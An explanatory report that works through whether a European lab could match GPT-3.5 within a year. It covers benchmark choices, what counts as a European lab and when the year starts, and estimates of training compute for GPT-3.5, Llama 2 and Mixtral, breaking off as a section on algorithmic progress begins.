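# Can a European lab build a GPT-3.5-level language model in one year, and what compute and data does it take?

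## The question and the ideas it needs

GPT-3.5 is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. OpenAI used one of them in ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. In the spring of 2023, the leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, were American, and no European company sold a comparable model.

Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, had offered a model called Luminous-Supreme since August 2022. Early in 2023 it published test results that put the model level with GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *A German AI startup just might have a GPT-4 competitor this year* described it as the first European model to reach that level, and noted that Europe had taken more than two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in May 2020. By the time Aleph Alpha published its results, OpenAI was selling the models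 that led to ChatGPT, and Google's PaLM model had beaten GPT-3 on almost every test. In mid-2023 Mistral AI, a new Paris company with no product, told investors it would outperform GPT-3.5 by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's report on the company's strategy memo.

Whether a promise like that is sensible depends on how much text, how many chips and how much time the model needs. To estimate these, the reader needs a rough picture of how developers make a language model, and a few units of measurement.

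### How developers make a language model

A developer starts by gathering an enormous amount of text, much of it from web pages, then removes the junk and duplicates and splits the rest into short units called tokens. Companies tend to disclose little about how they collect this text. Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), which announced a model discussed repeatedly below, says little more about the training data than that it came from the open web.

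Pre-training, the long and expensive stage, comes next. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 10%, the adjustment raises that probability slightly. The program repeats this across the whole collection of text. The model learns grammar and geography without anyone entering them by hand, because both improve its predictions. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing text but poor at being helpful. It may well respond to a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web.

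Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI (2022) described how it did this for ChatGPT. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model, a "reward model", to score replies as the trainers would, and adjusted the chatbot towards replies that scored well. It repeated this process several times. Mistral AI later used a shorter process for the assistant version of Mixtral. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), the company trained the model on example instructions and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The second step used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, so a small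 lab has one less model to build.

Last, the developer evaluates the model. Much of this work is running the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, on which random guessing scores 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 and that GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, later scored 86.4%. Developers also ask people which of several models' answers they prefer.

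### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two, a and b, and changing them gives a different line. A language model has billions, arranged in large tables. A table that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a list of 14,336 holds 4,096 × 14,336 parameters, or about 58.7 million, and Mixtral has hundreds of tables that size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Luminous-Supreme roughly matched it with 70 billion, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to how good a model is.

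A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word. Common words are usually one token each, and rare ones break into several. A novel of 90,000 words comes to about 120,000 tokens. Developers count their training text in hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is more than eight million novels of that length.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Calculating 2.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. A language model performs about two FLOP per token for every parameter it uses, so a model that uses 12.9 billion parameters per token performs roughly 26 billion FLOP on each token it reads. Running a trillion tokens through it without any learning would take 2.6 × 10²² FLOP (26 followed by 21 zeros). Training takes several times more FLOP per token, because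 the program must also work out how to correct each parameter.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done in the final training run. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, and people often confuse the two. Training compute excludes experiments and failed runs, so a lab needs to rent more computing capacity than the final run uses.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary ("dense") model every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Mixtral is built from 32 layers stacked on top of one another, and each layer has eight experts and a small router. For each token the router gives all eight experts a score, keeps the top two and converts their scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Both experts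 process the token, and the layer adds their outputs in those proportions. If the router picked the third and sixth experts, the output would be

y = 0.73 × E₃(x) + 0.27 × E₆(x)

where x is the list of numbers that stands for the token at that point. In the next layer a different router makes a fresh choice.

Such a model therefore has two sizes. Each Mixtral expert consists of three tables of 58.7 million parameters, about 176 million together. With eight experts in each of 32 layers, the experts have 45.1 billion parameters. The parts that every token uses add about 1.6 billion, which brings the total to 46.7 billion. (The name Mixtral 8x7B suggests 56 billion, but the eight experts share those other parts.) Each token uses only two of the eight experts in each layer, so its active parameters are 11.3 billion from the experts plus the shared 1.6 billion. These 12.9 billion active parameters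 determine the arithmetic per token.

The word "expert" is misleading, because Jiang and colleagues found no obvious sign that the experts specialised by subject. Biology abstracts, philosophy papers and technical papers were spread across the experts in much the same way. The patterns that did appear looked more related to syntax. For example, indentation in computer code kept going to the same experts.

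Mistral AI's announcement said that Mixtral matches the speed and cost of a 12.9-billion-parameter model. "Mixtral of Experts" qualifies that claim, noting that all 46.7 billion parameters must sit in memory, even those a given token doesn't use, and that routing adds some overhead. Still, a lab can enlarge the model by adding experts while keeping the arithmetic per token nearly constant, which is attractive if it is short of chips.

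### What GPT-3.5 was

OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT appeared. AIwire (2022) reported that week that the company described it as a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI built ChatGPT from one model in the series, which had finished training in early 2022 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI made little else public, and it never disclosed how many parameters GPT-3.5 has or how many tokens it was trained on. People often assume it has 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, but that is a guess. A European lab therefore could not have copied the recipe, so "GPT-3.5-level" has to mean a level of performance, and any figure for the compute behind the original is an outsider's estimate.

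### A fixed bar and a moving frontier

People who talk about Europe "catching up" often conflate three questions: whether a European lab can reach the level GPT-3.5 had in 2022, whether it can do so within a year, and whether it can match whoever is leading at the time.

The 2022 level is fixed, so new OpenAI releases can't raise it, and reaching it gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. The answer to whether a lab can reach it can therefore only change from no to yes. A competent lab should get there given enough time and a modest amount of money.

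A one-year limit makes the problem mostly one of logistics. The answer depends on how prepared the lab is when the year starts, because a team that has trained large models before and has already reserved chips can begin training sooner than a team that is still hiring. It also depends on the calendar year, because a lab that began in 2023 had worse chips and fewer published methods to draw on than one that begins today.

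The frontier is the set of most capable models at any given date. A lab trying to catch up with the leaders has to match a frontier that advances while it works. The research group Epoch AI tracks this progress with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If that pace holds, a lab that takes twelve months to match the model that led when it started will finish 14 points behind. For comparison, OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3, released seven months apart, differ by about 10 points.

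Mistral AI made its promise during an unusually long period without a change in the leading model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and, by Epoch AI's measure, led for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader after that, with a median lead of about seven weeks. GPT-3.5 was already OpenAI's second-best line of models in 2023, so a European lab could keep a promise to beat it by the deadline and still be behind the leader.

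Aleph Alpha reached GPT-3's level, but this took over two years, and by then the company was well behind the frontier. Fortune (2024) reported that by September 2024 it was no longer trying to outperform OpenAI's models.

### How far the models of late 2026 have moved

GPT-3.5 is now a very low bar. The starkest comparison comes from METR, a Californian group that tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people doing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are. How long the model itself takes, or could run unattended, is a separate matter. Lee gives these figures:

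| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The increase from half a minute to 12 hours is 1,440-fold, and the models have kept improving since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

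The exact factor is unreliable. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The two models were also measured on different tasks, because METR (2026) did not re-run GPT-3.5 when it enlarged its task set that January, partly because old models need a different software set-up. Neither problem suggests that GPT-3.5 is close to Claude Opus 4.6. The bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 is still 600 times GPT-3.5's horizon, and when METR re-measured two early versions of GPT-4, their estimates fell by 35% and 57%.

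An example from mathematics also illustrates the distance. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter writer thezvi mentioned the proof in passing in *AI #196*.

Ordinary office and research work is messier than a timed test, and the models do worse at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That rate has doubled in seven months, but the agents still fail more often than not on tasks far shorter than 12 hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from the group's own work.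 None met the standard the group expects of an employee. The problems reported in 2022 were more basic. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, could fail a question and then answer it correctly after a slight rewording, and was too wordy.

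## Deciding what counts as success

Judging a promise to beat GPT-3.5 within a year requires deciding which version of GPT-3.5 it means, which tests to use, which labs count as European and when the year starts. Under one set of choices, a European company succeeded in July 2023, before Mistral AI had released anything, but under another, Mistral's Mixtral still fell short that December.

### Which GPT-3.5

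During 2022 OpenAI offered programmers two models from the GPT-3.5 series, text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003, which continue the user's text. *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a copy of the company's documentation, describes their abilities as similar. In post-training, OpenAI taught text-davinci-002 to imitate example answers, but trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, the reward-based method it also used for ChatGPT. In March 2023 it added gpt-3.5-turbo, which was tuned for conversation and sold at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003.

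Even the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" covers more than one model, because OpenAI released dated snapshots and chose which one the name pointed to. According to a copy of its documentation on docs.rs, OpenAI scheduled a switch from the March snapshot to the June one for 27 June 2023. A promise made in mid-2023 to beat "GPT-3.5" could therefore mean either snapshot.

The 2022 versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would withdraw both text-davinci models on 4 January 2024. Outsiders can't run new tests on them, so a bar set at the 2022 level has to rest on old scores. The most useful scores are in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 but doesn't say which version of GPT-3.5 was used.

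### What the tests measure and how GPT-3.5 scored

On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, which covers 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, against GPT-3's 43.9%.

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics word problems. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, puts the total at 8,500, of which about 1,000 are for testing. A problem of this kind would be "A baker sells 14 loaves at €3 each and spends €18 on flour. How much money is left?" Each step is easy, but the model has to get all of them right. GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, while Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)* lists 9% for GPT-3. Some older tests separate the two models much less clearly. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, GPT-3 scored 78% and GPT-3.5 scored 85.5%.

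HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) both test programming. The model writes a short function from a description, and a computer runs the code to check its outputs. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on HumanEval in OpenAI's report and 52.2% on MBPP in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. The choice of test affects which model comes out ahead. Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral with GPT-3.5 on MBPP, where Mixtral won, but Mixtral scored 40.2% on HumanEval, well below GPT-3.5.

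MT-Bench tests conversation. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the replies from 1 to 10. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 scored 8.32.

Chatbot Arena replaces the grader with the public. A visitor to the website types a message, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only differences matter. If one model has a rating D points higher than another, its expected share of the votes between them is

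1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In December 2023 the two GPT-3.5 snapshots on the leaderboard had ratings of 1105 and 1117. With a 12-point lead, the higher-rated snapshot would win 51.7% of the votes against the other. GPT-4 Turbo, rated 1243, would win about 67% against the higher-rated snapshot.

The snapshots differ more on other measures. The table combines the leaderboard that Jiang and colleagues reproduced with figures from Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024)*. The last column is Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

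| Snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU | MT-Bench | Arena rating, Dec 2023 | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | – | 7.94 | 1105 | – |
| June 2023 | 69% | 8.39 | 1117 | 113 |
| November 2023 | 71% | 8.32 | – | 119 |
| January 2024 | 67% | – | – | 116 |

The June snapshot has the best MT-Bench score but the worst index score. The January 2024 snapshot scores lower than its predecessor on both measures that include it, so a lab aiming at "the current GPT-3.5" would have seen its target drop by four points on MMLU. A fixed target requires a named version or, failing that, a fixed set of scores.

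### How a score can mislead

Developers collect training text from the web, where test questions also circulate, so a model may have seen a question with its answer and simply remember it. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, another collection of tests, in GPT-4's training data and left those tests out of its results. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) points to evidence that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on other problems from its training data. It adds that outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's comparisons on human exams, because the company didn't release the questions.

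In that paper, ChatGPT instead took a university exam that students had also taken. It earned 20.5 of 40 points with GPT-3.5 and 24 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 score was about the student average, although the grader knew which answers came from GPT-4. New questions are the best protection against memorised answers, but one exam is far too small to set the standard for success, and nobody can now give a new exam to the 2022 models.

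Whether a model matches GPT-3.5 can depend on how it is tested. Jiang and colleagues report two GSM8K scores for Llama 2 70B, an open-weights model from Meta. It scored 53.6% when it saw five worked examples before each problem and answered once, and 69.6% when it saw eight examples, answered eight times, and the testers took its most common answer. GPT-3.5's score of 57.1% lies between the two, so the same model passes or fails depending on the procedure. OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 was also uneven. On GSM8K, OpenAI had GPT-4 write out its reasoning before answering but gave GPT-3.5 only the five examples. GPT-3.5 might well have scored higher with the same help.

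All these scores are for English. Llama 2 70B scores 69.9% on MMLU in English, just below GPT-3.5, but on translated versions it drops to 66.0% in Spanish, 65.1% in Italian, 64.3% in French and 64.2% in German. A lab could therefore match GPT-3.5 in English with a model that works noticeably worse in the languages most Europeans speak. A multilingual target would need its own GPT-3.5 baseline, because OpenAI translated MMLU to test GPT-4 but its GPT-3.5 score is for the English original.

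Votes and grades for conversation have a different weakness, because a pleasant style can raise them without any gain in knowledge. The December 2023 Chatbot Arena leaderboard includes two assistants built from the same Llama 2 70B base model. Meta's version had an Arena rating of 1077 and an MT-Bench score of 6.86. Tulu 2, which the Allen Institute for AI made with different post-training, had 1110 and 7.89. Post-training adds little knowledge, but this difference in post-training was enough to move the Arena rating from clearly below GPT-3.5 to the middle of GPT-3.5's range.

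Small differences in score may also be due to chance. With about 1,000 problems, a GSM8K score of 57% has a margin of error of plus or minus three percentage points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its margin is nearly eight points. A one-point lead over GPT-3.5 on either test is therefore too small to show that a model is better.

### A combined index as the bar

Combining many tests makes it harder for one lucky or leaked benchmark to decide the matter. Epoch AI's index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which stitches results from different benchmarks together so that one can compare models that took different tests. The method comes from school examinations. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and finds the values that best fit all known results under the formula

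expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two recent benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second. A model at 118, roughly GPT-3.5's level, should score 10% and 0.3%. Recent benchmarks are therefore nearly useless for judging whether a model has reached GPT-3.5's level, and a lab has to rely mostly on older ones.

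The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. In the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data up to December 2025, GPT-3.5 is at 118.6, Mixtral at 118.2 and the first GPT-4 at 125.8. However, GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain. Its range of 104 to 122 includes the central estimates for both InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from January 2022, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

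A forecaster also has to watch for revisions, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data, which changes the scores of old models that nobody has retested. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 scores 113 in Epoch AI's August 2026 table but 106 in Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)*. Mixtral scores 118 in the same table but 113 in Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B*. A question that asked for "at least 118 points" would resolve yes for Mixtral on the first figure and no on the second. A better question would ask for a score "at least as high as a named GPT-3.5 version in the same edition of the index".

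Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for benchmarks, and cites some evidence that makers of open-weights models do so more aggressively. The ranking may therefore overrate Mixtral, whose weights Mistral AI released. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, provides some reassurance: two of its results kept their direction when it replaced Epoch AI's index with one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though the replacement covered only 55% of the papers. The essay *General capability* objects that the distances on such a scale come from modelling assumptions, much as with IQ. That is a fair objection to trend lines, but it matters less here because the question needs only the order of two models.

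### Which labs are European

The simplest way to decide whether a lab is European is to check where it is headquartered, which company registers record. But a Paris firm can train on chips rented in Virginia, just as an American firm can train in Finland. The best criterion depends on the reason for asking. If the question is whether Europe has the skills, it matters where the researchers work. If the worry is that a foreign government or parent company could cut off access, where the machines are and who owns the lab matter more. Ownership should mean control, because a minority stake doesn't let an American investor decide what the lab trains.

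Success also depends on which countries count as European. Counting only the European Union would exclude Britain and Switzerland, and therefore the Swiss AI Initiative, which has trained a model called Apertus. The question is about technical ability, so there is no good reason to exclude either country.

Google DeepMind is hard to classify because its headquarters are in London but its parent company is American. Epoch AI labels it British and American in a December 2025 table, but only American in an August 2026 table. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro was at the top of the December 2025 table, so if the company counts as British, Europe was leading the world at the time.

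In March 2022 the same lab, then called DeepMind, presented Chinchilla, a model best known for the scaling rule that came with it. Epoch AI dates it two weeks after the first GPT-3.5 model and labels it British. DeepMind reported 67.5% on MMLU, only 2.5 points below GPT-3.5's score in the GPT-4 report and about level with the January 2024 snapshot. The gap is larger on the index, where Chinchilla scores 111.0. That is 7.7 points below GPT-3.5, slightly more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DeepMind didn't release the model, so outsiders couldn't test it. Calling Chinchilla a European GPT-3.5 would be an exaggeration, but it is evidence that someone in Europe knew how to train at this level in 2022. Under an ownership test it wouldn't count as European at all, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014.

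To count as a success, a lab has to have pre-trained the model itself, starting from random parameters. Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Beluga 2 in July 2023. The model has 116.8 points in Epoch AI's August 2026 table, ahead of the 113.0 for the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. But Stability AI started from Meta's Llama 2 70B, which is listed as the base model in the European Open Source AI Index, described in Kalra (2025). Meta had already paid for pre-training, the expensive part. If adapting someone else's model counted, the answer would show almost nothing about the compute or data needed to build one.

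### When the year starts and ends

Suppose a company registers in January, signs a contract for chips in June, begins its final pre-training run in October and releases the model the following March. The release comes 14 months after founding, nine months after the chip contract and five months after the start of training. The company misses a one-year deadline if the year starts at founding, but meets it easily if the year starts at either of the later dates.

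Counting from the founding date measures the feat that impresses investors, and the date is public, but an established lab can never succeed by this measure. Aleph Alpha, which was already selling Luminous-Supreme in 2022, could not have qualified in 2023 whatever it built. Counting from the first chip rental works for old and new labs alike, and it starts at about the time heavy spending does. But rental contracts are often confidential, and a lab with its own cluster or a grant of time on a public supercomputer has no rental date. For such a lab, the date it gained access would do instead. Counting from the start of training is the most generous choice and the easiest to abuse, because a lab that spends eight months on data and failed runs can count only from the run that worked.

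The one-year limit also needs a defined end point, because the choice can shift the date by months. OpenAI released ChatGPT months after training its model, and Aleph Alpha published test results months after it began selling Luminous-Supreme. Release is the best end point because outsiders can then check the model, and a finished model that nobody else can use proves little. Testers need some time after that. FutureSearch, which writes and answers forecasting questions, allowed 60 days in a question about the index score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. It also named the index and required the model's most capable public configuration, which leaves little room for argument.

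### Two wordings

The strict wording uses the founding date where there is one to use, requires European control and European machines, and leaves the testing to outsiders. It asks for every threshold at once, so one weak subject is enough to fail:

A lab succeeds if it releases a language model that meets the thresholds below within twelve months of its founding or, for an existing lab, of gaining access to the training chips. The lab must have its headquarters in Europe and no controlling owner elsewhere, and it must pre-train the model from random parameters on machines in Europe. Within 60 days of release, an outside tester must find that the model scores at least 70.0% on MMLU and 57.1% on GSM8K, each in English with five examples and one answer per question, and at least 48.1% on HumanEval with no examples. The model must also rate at least as high on Chatbot Arena as the best GPT-3.5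 snapshot on the same day's leaderboard.

The lenient wording keeps the requirement of original pre-training and gives way on nearly everything else. Google DeepMind qualifies, and so does a start-up that trains in America:

> Will a European lab release a language model within twelve months of starting the final training run, and report a score of at least 70% on MMLU in English? A lab is European if its main research team works in Europe, whoever owns it and wherever its chips are. It must have pre-trained the model from random parameters. The lab's own test counts, with any prompting method that it describes.

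## Estimating the training compute

Once a lab knows which scores its model must reach, it must estimate how much compute to pay for. Outsiders use two standard methods to estimate a model's training compute. The first uses the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and the second uses the chips involved and how long they ran.

### Counting operations

If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then

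training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Predicting a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Learning from the result requires calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error and what error to pass back to the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* estimates that each of these two calculations takes about as many FLOP as the prediction, so together they add about 4 FLOP per parameter and bring the total to about 6.

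For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters (Epoch AI, *Estimation*). The formula is a good rule of thumb. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported the same figure, according to Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models*. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

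### Counting chip time

The other method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is harder to estimate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and developers often don't report how much. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, but also cites about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. The same chips running for the same time can therefore do twice as much useful work in one lab as in another.

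Take ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. That chip peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at an assumed 30% utilisation the run took

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids guessing the utilisation. The two methods can give very different estimates even when the developer has been fairly open. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported 1.46 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, which at 40% utilisation gives 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times as much. In *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI uses a figure between the two.

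When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI can still estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It plots other models' scores against their known training compute and reads off the compute that usually goes with the model's score. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a database, but it can't show how much compute a score requires, because the estimate is calculated from an assumed relationship between the two. Epoch AI warns against using the estimates for that purpose.

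### What GPT-3.5 probably took

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3.5 took 2.578 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3. It labels the estimate "Speculative", which means that the true value has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 31 either way, or between 8.3 × 10²² and 8.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its table lists Nvidia's A100 as the training chip, leaves the parameter and token counts blank, and refers to a separate notebook for the calculation.

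Most of that range is hard to believe. The low end is about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, and the high end is nearly four times Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3.5 came between those two models in both time and ability, so its compute probably did too. That still leaves a wide range, because the GPT-4 estimate is 67 times GPT-3's compute.

Applying the operation count means assuming a size. Epoch AI notes that a Microsoft paper gave the usual guess, 175 billion parameters, but that its authors reportedly withdrew the paper because they didn't know the true count. If the number is right,

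D = 2.578 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 175 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens

or about eight times as much text as GPT-3 read. A 70-billion-parameter model would have needed 6.1 trillion tokens to use up the same compute. The figure of 2.5 trillion is at least plausible for the time. By September 2021 Google had trained a 137-billion-parameter model on 2.49 trillion tokens, at a cost of about 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The chip-time method adds little here because OpenAI disclosed neither how many chips it used nor how long training took. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation Epoch AI's figure corresponds to 5.7 million GPU-hours, but this is the same estimate in another unit.

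### Dividing a budget between parameters and tokens

A lab with a fixed compute budget could train a huge model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. The formula gives the same total for both, but the resulting models would perform very differently. The huge model would see too little text to use its full capacity, while the small one would eventually lack the capacity to learn more.

DeepMind's Chinchilla work of 2022 produced the standard answer, which is that the prediction error is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N turns the formula into

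training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

For GPT-3.5's estimated training compute, the optimal N is the square root of 2.578 × 10²⁴ / 120, or about 147 billion parameters, and the optimal D is 2.9 trillion tokens. If GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, it had 14 tokens per parameter, close to the optimum of 20, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored within 2.5 points of GPT-3.5 on MMLU with less than a quarter of GPT-3.5's estimated compute. The estimate for GPT-3.5 may be too high, or OpenAI's extra compute may have improved abilities that MMLU doesn't test, such as programming. Chinchilla's lower score on Epoch AI's index is some evidence for the second explanation.

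Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The models below used, or may have used, roughly the same training compute. The tokens-per-parameter ratios count only active parameters.

| Model | Date | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
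| GPT-3.5, if it has 175 billion parameters | 2022 | 175 billion | 2.5 trillion | 14 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute-optimal split | – | 147 billion | 2.9 trillion | 20 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DBRX (Databricks) | March 2024 | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 333 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google DeepMind) | March 2025 | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 519 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

### Why developers overtrain

The 20-to-1 rule minimises training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Every token that a finished model reads or writes takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. A company that expects many users will therefore spend more on training to get a smaller model.

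As a rough guide, a model a third of the optimal size needs about ten times as many tokens to reach the same prediction error. The lab would train a model with 49 billion parameters on 29 trillion tokens, instead of the optimal one with 147 billion parameters. That takes 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6 × 10²⁴ more than the optimal run. The smaller model then uses 196 billion fewer FLOP for each token served, so the savings equal the extra training compute after about 31 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million daily users, each using 2,000 tokens a day, would reach that point in five months.

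A start-up with a few thousand customers might never reach it. The start-up may still want to overtrain, because a small model fits on fewer chips and, if the weights are open, other people can run it on their own machines. But a lab that only wants to prove it can reach GPT-3.5's level shouldn't overtrain much, since that uses scarce training compute for savings the lab won't benefit from. Overtraining also takes more text, and 29 trillion tokens is far more than most labs can collect.

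### Two models that needed less

Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the estimate for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI's figure is slightly lower, at 8.1 × 10²³. Llama 2 70B scored 69.9% on MMLU, practically level with GPT-3.5, but it fell short on Chatbot Arena and, with one attempt per problem, on GSM8K. So 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP was enough to meet the lenient version of the bar, to within a tenth of a point on MMLU, but not quite enough for the strict one.

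Mistral AI never disclosed how many tokens it trained Mixtral on, but the number of active parameters determines the compute per token. Rounding that number to 13 billion gives 7.8 × 10²² FLOP per trillion tokens.

| Tokens, if Mixtral read | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-3.5's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 3% |
| 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 6% |
| 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12% |
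| 6 trillion | 4.7 × 10²³ | 18% |
| 8 trillion | 6.2 × 10²³ | 24% |
| 10 trillion | 7.8 × 10²³ | 30% |

Mixtral would have had to be trained on 33 trillion tokens to use as much compute as the central estimate for GPT-3.5, 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on less than half as many tokens, seven months later and with vastly more money. Mixtral therefore almost certainly used less compute than the GPT-3.5 estimate. It probably also used less than Llama 2 70B, which would be true if it was trained on fewer than 10.8 trillion tokens. Since Mixtral scored higher than GPT-3.5 on some tests and lower on others, this is good evidence that by December 2023 a European lab could roughly match GPT-3.5 with well under 10²⁴ FLOP.

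The saving is in arithmetic, and because of the overhead from routing, chip time may not fall in the same proportion.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Llama 2 and Mixtral needed less compute because methods and data had improved. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

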